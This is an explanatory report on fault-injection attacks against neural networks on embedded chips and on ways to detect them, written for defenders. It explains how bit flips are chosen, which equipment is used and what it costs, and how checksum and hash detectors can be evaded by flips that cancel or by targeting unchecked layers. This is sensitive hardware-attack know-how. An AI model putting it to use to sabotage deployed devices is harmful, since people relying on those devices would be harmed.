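# Detecting and logging fault-injection attacks on embedded neural networks

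## What is a fault-injection attack on an embedded neural network?

An embedded neural network is a trained network that runs on a small device such as a microcontroller, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) or an edge accelerator, often inside a product that anyone can open. In a fault-injection attack, someone deliberately disturbs the chip, for instance with a laser or a dip in the supply voltage, to make it store, read or compute something wrong. The attacker doesn't need a software bug or a manipulated input. The network usually then produces a wrong answer that looks ordinary and comes with no error message, which engineers call silent data corruption.

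A theoretical model showed in 1997 that hardware faults could break encryption, according to the introductory survey *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *DeepBaR* (2024) dates the first proposal to attack neural networks with fault injection to 2017, and *SNIFF* (2020) dates the first practical attack, which used a laser on a general-purpose microcontroller, to 2018.

### One inference on a small chip

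*Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* (Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) studies a typical case, a network running on an ARM Cortex-M4, a common 32-bit microcontroller, with 512 KB of flash memory and 128 KB of RAM. The network classifies small grey images of clothes into ten classes and has 70,914 parameters of one byte each. The device stores the parameters, nearly all of them weights, in flash, which keeps its contents without power. It stores intermediate results in SRAM, which loses its contents when the power is off. Larger devices often keep the weights in a separate memory chip.

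To classify an image, the processor works through the network layer by layer. For each neuron it loads an input value and a weight, multiplies them, adds the product to a running total and moves on to the next pair. Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, print this inner loop from NNoM, the open-source library that both teams used. It consists of two loads and a multiply-and-add, and after the last pair a shift and a clip bring the total back to 8 bits. In symbols, a neuron computes

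a = σ(w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + … + b),

where the x are inputs, the w are weights, b is a constant called the bias and σ is the activation function. The usual activation function, ReLU, keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. The result, called an activation, becomes an input to the next layer. Convolutional layers do the same sums with small grids of weights, called filters, that slide across the image. The last layer yields ten scores, and the device reports the class with the highest.

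### Why the position of a flipped bit matters

Training normally produces weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantisation converts them to lower-precision integers so that they fit in a small memory, and 8 bits per weight is standard on microcontrollers. A signed 8-bit integer ranges from −128 to 127. Its lowest bit is worth 1, the next 2, and so on up to 64, while the top bit is worth −128.

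A bit flip changes a single bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. If a weight of 12 is stored as the signed 8-bit integer 00001100, flipping the lowest bit changes it to 13, and flipping the top bit changes it to −116. With a matching input of 50 and other products that add up to 1,000, the neuron's correct total is 1,600. Flipping the lowest bit makes the total 1,650, which may well change nothing in later layers. Flipping the top bit makes it −4,800, and ReLU then sets the neuron's output to zero for this input.

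Even flipping the highest bit causes a limited error. In a layer whose largest weight is just under 1, NNoM represents 1.0 as the integer 128, so the flip changes the weight from about 0.09 to about −0.91. The error is large, but −0.91 is still a value that a weight in this layer could have had.

A single bit flip can change a floating-point weight by many orders of magnitude. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a number e, and 23 fraction bits m, and its value is (−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.m. The weight 0.5 has e = 126. Flipping its top exponent bit changes e to 254 and the weight to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping its lowest fraction bit changes the weight by less than a ten-millionth. Any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in the top exponent position, and trained weights typically lie between −1 and 1, as Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026)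 note in *The Weight of a Bit*. Practically every weight in a floating-point model is therefore one flip away from an enormous value or from the special code for "not a number", which makes every sum that includes it "not a number" too.

The ranges below are those that Breier and colleagues list; the last column is arithmetic.

| Format | Bits | Range | Example of a worst single flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
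| FP32 (floating point) | 32 | ±3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.5 becomes 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 (floating point) | 16 | ±6.55 × 10⁴ | 0.5 becomes 32,768 |
| INT8 (integer) | 8 | −128 to 127 | 12 becomes −116 |
| INT4 (integer) | 4 | −8 to 7 | 3 becomes −5 |

Quantisation protects less than the table suggests, because many quantised models keep a few numbers in wider formats. TensorFlow Lite, a widely used deployment framework, stores biases as 32-bit integers. Flipping a high-order bit in a bias shifts every output of its channel, on every input. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) compared random flips in six quantised image and speech networks. The expected squared change in the raw class scores was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical 32-bit bias tensor as for one in a typical 8-bit tensor. The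 8-bit tensors hold at least 90% of the bits, so a random flip is nearly always harmless, which may be why this weakness drew little attention. The weakness also depends on the deployment tool, since NNoM quantises biases to 8 bits as well.

### How an attacker injects a fault

A digital chip passes values from one register to the next at each tick of its clock, and each signal has to settle before the tick arrives. A register captures a wrong value if a clock glitch makes the tick come too early or a voltage glitch slows the signals down. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil above the chip induces a voltage inside it, with much the same result over a smaller area. A laser creates a current directly in the transistors it strikes. Rowhammer is a software technique in which a program repeatedly reads the same rows of DRAM, the main memory of larger devices, until cells in neighbouring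 rows lose their charge and flip.

| Method | Equipment cost, US$ | What it reaches | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock or voltage glitch | 50 to 600 | The chip as a whole | Connection to the clock or supply |
| Electromagnetic pulse | 4,000 to over 10,000 | A small area, not a single bit | Probe close to the chip; package can stay closed |
| Laser | 500 to over 50,000 | Down to a single bit | Opened package |
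| Rowhammer | No figure | Vulnerable DRAM cells only | A program on the device |

Liu and colleagues estimated the costs, mostly from retail prices. They also give success rates of 1.4% for glitching, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and about 100% for lasers, but each figure comes from a different experiment on a different target, so the rates are useful for little more than ranking the methods. Spending more mainly buys precision. The first laser attack, in 2002, used a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer, and it caused random faults. Hitting a chosen bit takes more elaborate equipment. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) describes a bench that does this with two independently movable infrared spots and timing adjustable in steps of a few nanoseconds.

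Rowhammer needs no physical access, but it does not work against a microcontroller that holds its weights in flash. Glitching does not always require physical access either. *DeepBaR* cites two attacks, CLKSCREW and VoltJockey, that remotely disturbed the clock or voltage of ARM processors by misusing their power-management software.

### Four kinds of fault

For anyone trying to notice an attack, the injection tool matters less than where the error ends up.

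Some fault-injection attacks corrupt the network's stored weights. Rowhammer does this in DRAM, and Breier and colleagues did it with one electromagnetic pulse aimed at an SRAM chip that held the weights. Such a fault is persistent, meaning it stays in memory and affects every inference until the device reloads the data.

Data can also be corrupted in transit between memory and processor. Dumont and colleagues fired a laser at a microcontroller's flash memory at the moment the processor read a weight. The extra current made the circuit read the targeted bit as a 1 regardless of its stored value, and the stored byte did not change. A fault in the top bit turns a weight of 12 into −116 but leaves a negative weight unchanged, because its top bit is already 1. The fault is transient, meaning it affects one computation and then disappears.

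In a corrupted computation, the weights and inputs are intact, but the arithmetic or the final comparison goes wrong. Clock glitches can cause errors in the multiply-and-add units of an FPGA. *Precision Strike* (Malik, Aydin and Aysu, 2025) describes an attack that needs only one glitch, timed to the last step of a network running on an FPGA, when the circuit picks the highest score.

A fault may also make the processor skip an instruction. Gaine and colleagues made a processor skip the branch that repeats the loop over a layer's filters, so the loop ended early and the remaining filters were never applied. In the attack behind *DeepBaR*, skipping a jump inside ReLU forces the neuron's output to zero, whatever total the neuron had computed.

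These kinds of fault can overlap. A laser can change the bits of an instruction as the processor reads it, turning it into one that does nothing, which is both a fault in transit and a skipped instruction. One pulse generator can also produce several kinds of fault. Corrupted stored weights, however, stay in memory, where a later inspection can find them, while the other three kinds usually leave memory unchanged.

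### What the attacker wants, and which bits to flip

An untargeted attack, the crudest kind, aims to degrade accuracy by making the network fail as often as possible on any input. A targeted attack seeks a specific wrong answer, such as reading a stop sign as a particular speed limit, ideally while everything else still works. A backdoor is a further refinement. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, planted a hidden behaviour in a network beforehand and used the fault as the trigger, so the network behaved normally until the fault was injected.

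The remaining aim is to steal the model by analysing its faulty outputs. *SNIFF* described how flipping the signs of values inside a network reveals its weights, and in simulation the method recovered them with an error of around 10⁻¹³. An attacker could also use faults to stop the device from working, but cutting the power is easier.

An attacker who wants to ruin a network's accuracy with few faults has to choose them well. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) presented the search method that later work has used as a benchmark. The method needs a small batch of test inputs and the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. It uses the gradient of the loss, which training uses to reduce the loss, to estimate how much flipping each stored bit would raise it. The search tries the most promising flips one at a time, measuring the effect of each and then undoing it, and makes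 the most damaging one permanent. It repeats this until the network is useless.

The search cut the accuracy of a quantised ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from 69.5% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. An accuracy of 0.1% is chance level for a thousand classes. Flipping a hundred random bits lowered the same network's accuracy by less than 1%.

This early result came from a simulation that assumed an attacker who knew every weight, had test data and could flip any bit. *DeepHammer* (2020) dropped the last assumption by restricting the search to bits that could be flipped in the victim's memory, and *T-BFA* (2020) adapted the search to produce wrong answers chosen by the attacker. Later attacks have needed fewer bit flips, and *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) cites one that succeeds with a single critical bit on average.

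The attack by Abumandour and colleagues requires knowing only the network's architecture, not its weights, and needs no search. It can use a flip anywhere in the small high-precision tensors described above. When the attacker could place flips freely in those tensors, the attack reduced each of ten models to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs. The median successful run took no more than 24 flips, somewhat more than the 13 cited above.

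Newer kinds of network show the same contrast between random and chosen bit flips. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that naive flips left the actions of a quantised robot-control model essentially unchanged, while flips ranked by gradient reduced its task success to zero. Tolerance of random errors, such as those caused by radiation or ageing memory, is therefore poor evidence that a network can resist an attacker.

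### Integrity checks, anomaly detectors and event tracing

An integrity check tests whether data or code still match a trusted reference, such as the weights and program the manufacturer installed. The simplest version computes a short fingerprint of the stored weights and compares it with one taken at the factory. This check doesn't detect a laser attack that changes a weight only on its way to the processor, because the stored weight stays the same.

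An anomaly detector learns how the device normally behaves and raises an alarm when its behaviour changes. It might monitor the network's activations, its outputs, or the supply voltage, so it can detect faults that leave no trace in memory. However, an unusual input can trigger a false alarm, and a well-chosen fault may look normal.

Neither repairs anything by itself. When Abumandour and colleagues tried their attack against DeepDyve, a defence that runs a second "shadow" model beside the main one, DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs after the attack but could not restore the correct outputs. Somebody then has to decide whether to reload the weights, withdraw the device or distrust last week's results, and an alarm doesn't provide enough information for that decision. Event tracing records what the device did, in order: which model was loaded, which checks ran and failed, when the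 supply voltage dipped, and which answers the device gave in the meantime. An investigator can use this record to reconstruct what happened and when, provided that the attacker could not alter it as well.

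## What have attacks on real chips shown about the faults to be detected?

Much of the research on faults in neural networks relies on simulation, in which a program changes some weights and measures how far the accuracy falls. Real faults often freeze the device or make it restart, which a simulated bit flip never does. These side effects are valuable to a monitor because a crash or an absurd output can reveal an attack. Physical experiments are therefore the better guide to what a detector has to find, but few have been done. Hommes and colleagues list 17 besides their own, published from 2018 to 2026. Nearly all used microcontrollers or FPGAs, and only one used a commercial chip built specifically to run neural networks.

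### Four outcomes on the Neural Compute Stick

That chip is inside the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB stick that runs image networks. A host computer loads a network onto the stick, sends it images and receives scores. In a two-page feasibility study in 2025, Bhasin and colleagues attacked a small network on the stick with several electromagnetic pulses in a row. According to Hommes and colleagues, 21% of the injections succeeded. Bhasin and colleagues did not examine whether the stick stayed faulty afterwards.

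Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) examined this in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, using a single pulse per trial and three standard 1,000-class image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-11). Without a pulse, the networks correctly classified 72%, 78% and 71% of a fixed set of 512 images, respectively. Each trial began by reloading the network and running a known image through it to confirm that it worked.

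An automated search for sensitive spots on the chip used about 16,000 trials. The search favoured trials likely to cause faults, so the share that did is not a fault rate. The rates come from another 1,536 trials at one sensitive spot. For each network, 256 pulses arrived during inference and 256 shortly before it, while the stick was idle with the network already loaded.

The researchers sorted the results into four outcomes:

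- **No change:** accuracy stayed within one percentage point of normal.
- **Small silent corruption:** accuracy moved by between one and fifty points.
- **Lasting collapse:** accuracy fell by more than fifty points and stayed down until the host reloaded the network.
- **Hang:** the stick returned no valid result and needed a power cycle.

| Network | Pulse | No change | Small corruption | Lasting collapse | Hang |
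| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | During inference | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | During inference | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | During inference | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18 | Idle | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50 | Idle | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11 | Idle | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |
| Total (arithmetic) | | 736 | 109 | 378 | 313 |

Of the 1,536 pulses, 800 had a measurable effect. A simple timer on the host that raises an alarm when no answer arrives would have caught the 313 hangs, or 39% of the 800. In the other 487 trials, the stick returned wrong answers as if they were normal results.

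The share of effective pulses that a timer catches also varies a lot. For VGG-11, it would have been 54% during inference but only 18% when the stick was idle. Kučerák and colleagues have no confirmed explanation for this difference. A detection rate measured on one network may be a poor predictor of the rate for another network on the same chip.

The mix of outcomes changed again when the host queued several images at once, as a busy product might. For ResNet-50, hangs from pulses during inference rose from about 25% to about 48%, and almost no completed trial was free of errors. The second finding is weak because the comparison used only 128 images per trial, and the researchers report that with so few images, their choice of threshold alone emptied the "no change" category.

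Some small corruptions persisted, with the network giving the wrong label for the same few images each time. Others affected only the inference that the pulse hit, and the same image got its normal label on the next run. Running an image twice would detect the second kind but not the first. There were probably more than 109 small corruptions, because the researchers describe typical persistent cases as one or two changed labels in 512. Such cases would count as "no change" because they fall well within the one-point margin, which is about five images.

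### A collapsed network that still answers

Lasting collapse occurred in 18% to 31% of trials, depending on the network and the timing. Accuracy fell below 5% for all three networks and stayed there for the rest of the trial. Reloading the network restored accuracy in every case, so the pulse had done no permanent damage and had corrupted something the host had loaded onto the stick.

For 22 collapses of ResNet-50, the researchers recorded the raw scores as well as the labels. In 12 of them, the scores had reached the limits of the chip's number format, ±1,023.5, whereas normal scores run from about −10 to +30. In those 12, the network gave the same class for every image, but the class varied between collapses even though the pulses were identical. This kind of collapse would be easy to notice from the size of the scores or the repeated class.

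The other 10 collapses would be harder to spot. All scores stayed in their normal range, and the network still used about half as many classes as before. Its most frequent class came up for roughly 8% of images, compared with 0.4% normally. To detect this, an application would have to collect many answers and know roughly how often each class should appear.

The inference interface reported neither form. OpenVINO, the Intel software that the host uses to access the stick, reports whether a request finished and returns the scores. After a collapse, the requests still finished and the scores arrived in the expected format, in which even 1,023.5 is a valid number. The host couldn't tell that the scores were wrong because it had nothing to compare them with. It couldn't inspect the network either, because OpenVINO has no function for reading the weights back from the stick, and Intel publishes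 no debugging interface for the chip's internal state.

The application therefore needs its own reference, such as a test image with a known answer, which is one of the defences Kučerák and colleagues propose. A single image may not be enough, because in the less obvious form of collapse, about 23% of images still got the same label as they did from the intact network.

Pulses to the idle stick produced perhaps the most awkward result for a defender. They caused 190 collapses in 768 trials, while pulses during inference caused 188. The idle-stick faults came after the network was loaded and before the first real image, so checking the network as it loads would miss them all, and watching the chip only while it computes would miss the moment of attack. Sensitive spots on an idle stick seem to be rare, though. When the researchers pulsed 2,750 random points before inference, only three trials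 ended in a clear collapse.

The experiments could not show exactly what had changed. Kučerák and colleagues consider three candidates: the weights, the compiled program that arrives with them, and settings such as scaling factors that the chip stores when it loads a network. Checking only the weights would miss changes to the other two.

All of these figures come from one stick, pulsed at a spot the researchers chose because pulses there often corrupted results and seldom caused hangs. The 18% to 31% success rate therefore applies to a prepared attacker, and a random pulse would succeed far less often. The researchers also did not run an equally long series without pulses to measure how often the stick fails by itself. Spontaneous failure seems unlikely to explain the results, however, because the collapses clustered at particular places on the chip, and when the researchers repeated a 64-trial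 test on another day, each outcome count matched to within one trial.

### What corrupted weights look like

In an earlier experiment, Breier and the same two colleagues stored the weights of four image classifiers in a separate memory chip, hit the chip with one pulse, and copied the damaged weights to a desktop computer to measure the accuracy. Because the classifiers ran on the desktop computer, the pulse can only have corrupted the stored weights. They tested 352 damaged models across four number formats.

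"One fault" here means one pulse, which changed 6% to 7.5% of the bits in a 4 MB block of weights, or at least two million bits. The damage was highly regular. Whole rows of bytes took the same value, and repeated pulses at the same place corrupted the same addresses, even days later. Any comparison with a clean copy would reveal damage on this scale, and an integrity check would detect it much more easily than the 13 chosen flips of the original bit-flip search.

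The effect on accuracy depended on the format and on which part of the network the block came from. Chance level is 0.1%.

| Network and format | Accuracy before | First layers hit | Middle hit | Last layers hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11, FP32 | 68.31% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, FP16 | 68.34% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11, INT8 | 68.19% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, INT4 | 68.16% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |
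| ResNet-18, INT8 | 68.77% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
| ResNet-34, INT8 | 72.58% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% |
| ResNet-50, INT8 | 75.24% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| ResNet-50, INT4 | 74.68% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |

The accuracy of the three floating-point ResNets, which the table leaves out, fell close to chance wherever the pulse struck, mainly because some weights became invalid numbers. After one pulse, an average of 1.27% of the 32-bit weights in the block had turned into the code for "not a number", or about 13,000 of the roughly one million weights in a 4 MB block. In the 16-bit format the share was only 0.10%, but that still ruined nearly every model. Many other weights remained valid but became enormous, up to about 10³⁸ in the 32-bit format.

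Total failure of this kind is easy to detect. A properly trained network contains no invalid weights, so one pass over the memory would find any that appeared, and a test of the final scores would find most cases even sooner. A developer has to add the test, because the invalid values in this experiment were of the "quiet" type, which normally passes through a calculation without triggering a hardware error. Any comparison with such a value counts as false, so a simple search for the highest score can return the first class on the list, which looks like an ordinary answer.

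Integer formats have no code for an invalid number. Every possible byte is a legitimate weight, so a memory scan can't detect a fault without a reference to compare against. Integer models kept more of their accuracy, except when the pulse hit the first layers. Breier and colleagues attribute this to the format's limited range. Their pulses often produced a byte of all ones, which represents −1 in the signed format they used, although they describe it as the largest possible weight. Many of the damaged weights were therefore close to zero, as if they had been deleted. A fault that produced large values might well hurt integer models more than these figures suggest.

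A pulse to the middle section of the 8-bit VGG-11 altered roughly 600,000 weights but left its accuracy practically unchanged. These weights belong to one very large layer with plenty of redundancy. Monitoring only the network's answers would miss the attack, but a memory check would find clear evidence of it.

This experiment had no processor running the network beside the memory, so it cannot show whether a complete device would also have crashed. The memory chip also lacked the error correction that many larger systems have.

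In a 2025 experiment (summarised by Breier et al. and by Hommes et al.), Goswami et al. attacked weights stored in a memory that keeps its contents without power. Accuracy fell by up to 40%, with the largest drops in small networks. Switching such a device off and on again would presumably not help, because it would load the same damaged weights.

### Faults that leave the memory unchanged

Laser attacks on microcontrollers show the opposite case, where the answers are wrong but the memory is intact. *DeepLaser* (2018) describes the first practical attack, in which the laser made the processor skip instructions in the activation functions. Faults in most of these functions only produced a wrong number, but faults in softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities, produced invalid outputs, as Hommes and colleagues note in their survey.

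Later clock-glitch attacks cut the softmax loop short, so that the device put every image in the first class and gave all the other classes a score of exactly zero. A monitor could look for that pattern, since real probabilities are seldom so extreme.

Laser faults on flash reads leave less to detect, because they alter a weight only on its way to the processor. Dumont and colleagues showed in 2021 that such faults are repeatable and that two beams can change two bits at once. In 2023, Dumont and colleagues tried them on a small network that classifies irises into three species. About five altered bits per inference cut its accuracy from 96% to 30%, roughly what guessing would achieve. A check of the stored weights could have detected the attack only if the laser had fired while the check was reading them. However, the attacker must repeat the faults for every inference.

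Gaine and colleagues made a processor skip single instructions while it classified images of clothes. What a monitor could have detected depended on which instruction was skipped. When the skip ended the first layer's loop almost immediately, that layer produced almost no new output, so the later layers used values left in RAM from the previous image and the network repeated its previous answer. At a door with face recognition, this fault could let an intruder in straight after an authorised person. The next normal inference overwrites the evidence in RAM.

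Gaine and colleagues consider run time the only remaining clue to the attack. Judging by layer sizes, the first layer does about 7.5% of this network's multiplications, so skipping it should make a run noticeably shorter. Ending the loop later saves less time but also reduces accuracy less. In simulation, accuracy stayed between 75% and 82% when the loop ended at the 17th of 32 filters, and the physical results closely followed the simulated curve.

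Measuring run time does little to detect the team's other two faults, which disturb only a few instructions out of millions. One corrupted the bias of a single neuron. For the four neurons that the researchers report in detail, accuracy dropped from 77% to between 26% and 41% with a laser, and to between 35% and 56% with electromagnetic pulses. With the laser, the corrupted bias was far larger than normal, which a range check could catch. The network's answers were lopsided too. With the first neuron's bias corrupted, it classified about half of the 100 test images as "T-shirt", one of ten classes.

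The other fault stopped ReLU from setting negative values to zero. When a laser caused this fault, accuracy was hardly affected, at 74%, and probably no monitor that checks the network's answers would have detected it. Electromagnetic pulses aimed at the same instruction lowered accuracy to 61%, apparently because they sometimes also forced a positive value to zero.

With electromagnetic pulses, the board also froze or restarted many times while the researchers were looking for the chip's sensitive area. This happened less often with the laser. Unexplained restarts may therefore be the best warning of a clumsy attack, provided that the attacker practises on the device that keeps the log.

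### Phantom and missing objects

All of these networks were classifiers, which give every image exactly one label. A camera or drone more often runs an object detector, which returns a list of the objects it finds. A fault in a detector can add an object to the list or remove one.

*From Glitches to Leaks* (2026), a conference report on fault injection against a commercial neural processor, describes how attackers, after thousands of trials, could produce phantom detections and make real objects disappear without triggering any system-level fault. The phantom detections had high confidence scores, so the usual precaution of discarding low-confidence results would not have removed them. It would not have helped with the missing objects either, because an object that isn't detected has no score to check.

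In *Glitching Edge AI*, a training session from the test-equipment company Keysight, Van Woudenberg and Velegalati report the same outcomes from voltage glitches on a commercial neural processor, along with altered confidence scores. Again, the system kept running as though no fault had occurred. It is unclear whether the two accounts describe the same experiments. Neither summary gives a success rate or the duration of the errors, so they show that such faults are possible on commercial hardware but not how common they are.

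### Visible signs by type of fault

The last column lists what a suitable monitor could have observed. In most of these experiments no such monitor was running.

| Fault | Duration | Visible sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hang or crash | Until restart | No answer in time, or an unexplained restart |
| Lasting collapse, scores at the limit | Until the network is reloaded | Same class for every input; scores far outside the normal range |
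| Lasting collapse, scores in the normal range | Until the network is reloaded | Wrong answers to most known inputs; some classes far too frequent |
| Small persistent corruption | Until the network is reloaded | Wrong labels for a few inputs, the same ones each time |
| Small transient corruption | One inference | A different answer when the same input runs again |
| Corrupted floating-point weights | Until a clean copy replaces them | Invalid or enormous numbers; memory differs from the reference |
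| Corrupted integer weights | Until a clean copy replaces them | Memory differs from the reference; accuracy may look normal |
| Weight altered on its way from flash | One read | Wrong answer while the stored weights pass every check |
| Layer cut short | One inference | Shorter run time; possibly a repeat of the previous answer |
| Corrupted bias | One inference | Unusually large value inside the network; one class too frequent |
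| Softmax loop cut short | One inference | First class every time, with all other scores at zero |
| Phantom or missing object | Not reported | No system error; phantom detections have high confidence |

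## Can a device tell that its stored weights have changed?

A device needs a trusted reference to detect damaged integer weights. The simplest is a second copy of all the weights, but that doubles the memory they need. Practical methods store something much smaller, so each misses some changes.

### Parity and error-correcting codes

A parity check stores one extra bit with each byte, set so that the total number of ones is even. The weight 12, stored as 00001100, has two ones, so its parity bit is 0. Flipping the top bit makes three ones, and the check fails. Flipping any two bits of the same byte keeps the count even, so the check passes.

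Error-correcting memory typically adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which takes the same 12.5% of extra space. Each check bit is the parity of a different selection of data bits. The combination of checks that fail after a single flip identifies the flipped bit, and the memory controller corrects it. If two bits in a word flip, the controller reports an error but can't correct it. Three flips can look like a single flip, which leads the controller to change a fourth bit that was correct. Four well-chosen flips turn one valid word into another, so the checks detect no error.

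These codes work well against radiation and ageing, which rarely flip several bits in one word, but they are weaker against an attacker. Abumandour and colleagues point out that researchers have used Rowhammer to flip bits in memory chips with error correction. Breier and colleagues fired electromagnetic pulses at a memory chip and changed so many bits that a 72-bit word would have contained four or five wrong ones on average. Error correction could not have repaired that many, although it would almost certainly have reported errors somewhere in the block.

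### Sums over groups of weights

A checksum covers several weights at once. For example, the four 8-bit weights 12, −7, 30 and 5 add up to 40. Flipping the top bit of 12 turns it into −116 and the sum into −88, so the device can detect the change by comparing the new sum with the stored one. If the attacker also flips the top bit of −7, that weight becomes 121. The two errors cancel, so the sum is 40 again and the check passes.

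Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, built a detector from such sums. It protects a network whose weights lie in DRAM against an attacker who uses Rowhammer to flip the bits that the gradient search selects. RADAR divides each layer into groups, adds up each group to get a sum M, and keeps only two bits of the result:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2.

The device stores these two bits, S_A and S_B, for each group of weights in on-chip memory. During inference, it recomputes them from the weights that arrive from DRAM and compares the results with the stored bits. One top-bit flip changes M by 128, which always inverts S_B. Two top-bit flips in the same direction change M by 256, which inverts S_A.

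| Change to the group 12, −7, 30, 5 | Sum M | S_A, S_B | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 0, 0 | Passes |
| Top bit of 12 | −88 | 1, 1 | Caught |
| Top bits of 12 and 30 | −216 | 1, 0 | Caught |
| Top bits of 12 and −7 | 40 | 0, 0 | Missed |
| Second-highest bit of 12 | 104 | 0, 0 | Missed |

The full sum would have exposed the last change, but the two-bit version doesn't. Li and colleagues accept this because the gradient search mostly flips top bits. In their 100 simulated attacks on ResNet-18, 913 of 1,000 flips were in top bits. Other attacks target top bits less consistently. In *DeepNcode*, Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) ran three attack methods on 8-bit networks and found a changed top bit in about 80% of 158,310 altered weights.

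RADAR uses two secrets to protect against flips that cancel each other out. One is the grouping, which puts weights that lie far apart in memory into the same group. If the next four weights are −20, 9, 3 and 14, and the device groups every second weight, then 12 and −7 belong to different groups, with sums of 25 and 21. The double flip that previously went unnoticed changes these sums to −103 and 149, so both groups fail the test.

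The other secret is a key that decides whether the device adds or subtracts each weight. If it subtracts −7, the original group sums to 54, and the double flip changes the sum to −202, which inverts S_A.

The key hides the blind spots from an attacker but doesn't reduce their number. With random signs, any two top-bit flips in the same group cancel half the time, including the same-direction pairs that the plain sum would have caught. The secrecy also looks weak, because the key has only 16 bits and presumably repeats within a large group. Weights 16 places apart would then always have the same sign, and an attacker who worked out the grouping could choose a pair of them whose flips cancel.

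On ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 flips per attack. One detected flip is enough to raise the alarm, so the share of attacks detected may be higher than 96%. RADAR needed 5.6 KB of storage for groups of 512 weights and added less than 1% to the inference time on a simulated processor. In another simulation, Li and colleagues flipped ten random top bits in a layer of 512 weights and repeated this a million times. With groups of 32, about ten rounds went undetected, a miss rate of 10⁻⁵. Because the flips were random, this result is weak evidence of how well RADAR would detect an attacker who looks for pairs of flips that cancel.

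RADAR identifies which group of weights failed, so it can also limit the damage by setting that whole group to zero. In one test, ten bit flips cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%. Zeroing the failed groups restored accuracy to 61% with groups of 512 weights, and to 66% with groups of 128, which need four times the storage.

Velčický and colleagues object that one more fault, in the stored signature, would defeat the scheme. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot alter on-chip memory, which is reasonable for Rowhammer attacks but not for laser attacks.

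### A hash of the most sensitive layers

A hash function mixes its inputs instead of adding them, so errors seldom cancel. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, chose the Pearson hash, which suits small processors. It uses a table T that contains the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. The device goes through a layer's weights x₁, x₂, … one by one and updates a running value h:

hᵢ = T[hᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ],

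where ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The last value of h is the layer's 8-bit signature.

In the group above, flipping the top bit of 12 changes h at the first step. T never gives the same output for two different inputs, so h stays wrong as −7, 30 and 5 are processed. The hash therefore always detects a change to a single weight. If −7 changes as well, only one of the 256 possible bytes in that position would return h to its correct value, so the chance of missing a change to two or more weights is about 1 in 256, or 0.4%.

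HASHTAG saves time by hashing only the layers an attacker is most likely to target. It estimates each weight's sensitivity as the square of the weight times its loss gradient, and it scores each layer by averaging its five highest sensitivities. Each checked layer needs 257 bytes of storage, 256 for the table and one for the signature.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran the gradient-based bit-flip attack 50 times on each of six image classifiers. Checking the hash of one layer's weights was enough to detect every attack on VGG-11 and AlexNet. ResNet-18 and ResNet-20 needed two layers, ResNet-34 needed three and MobileNetV2 needed five. With three layers, the detection rate for MobileNetV2 was 96.2%, although a rate over 50 equally weighted attacks should be a multiple of 2%. Hashing took 0.1 to 1.8 milliseconds per inference on an embedded board, less than 1% of the inference time. It raised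 no false alarms because unchanged weights always give the same hash.

### What HASHTAG's provable bound assumes

The paper calls HASHTAG the first such detector with provable guarantees. It gives the lower bound on detection as (1/256)ⁿ, where n is the number of layers in which the attacker changed more than one weight. This is evidently the probability of a miss, since otherwise detection would become less likely as more layers were attacked. The detection rate is therefore at least 1 − (1/256)ⁿ, or 99.6% for one layer.

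The derivation covers only the layers that the device hashes. An attack confined to other layers goes unnoticed, whatever the hash. The paper's threat model lets the attacker know which layers the device checks, but the experiments used the ordinary search, which does not use that knowledge. An attacker who did use it would search only the unchecked layers, and would probably need more flips but would not be detected. Even the ordinary search flipped some bits in unchecked layers. Checking two layers of ResNet-18 was enough to catch at least one flip in every attack, but covering all the flips required checking seven.

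Javaheripi and Koushanfar also leave out random flips because, they argue, even many of them do little harm, but that doesn't hold for physical attacks. Breier and colleagues ruined an 8-bit ResNet-18 with a single pulse on its last layers, and HASHTAG would have missed the damage if it had been checking other layers.

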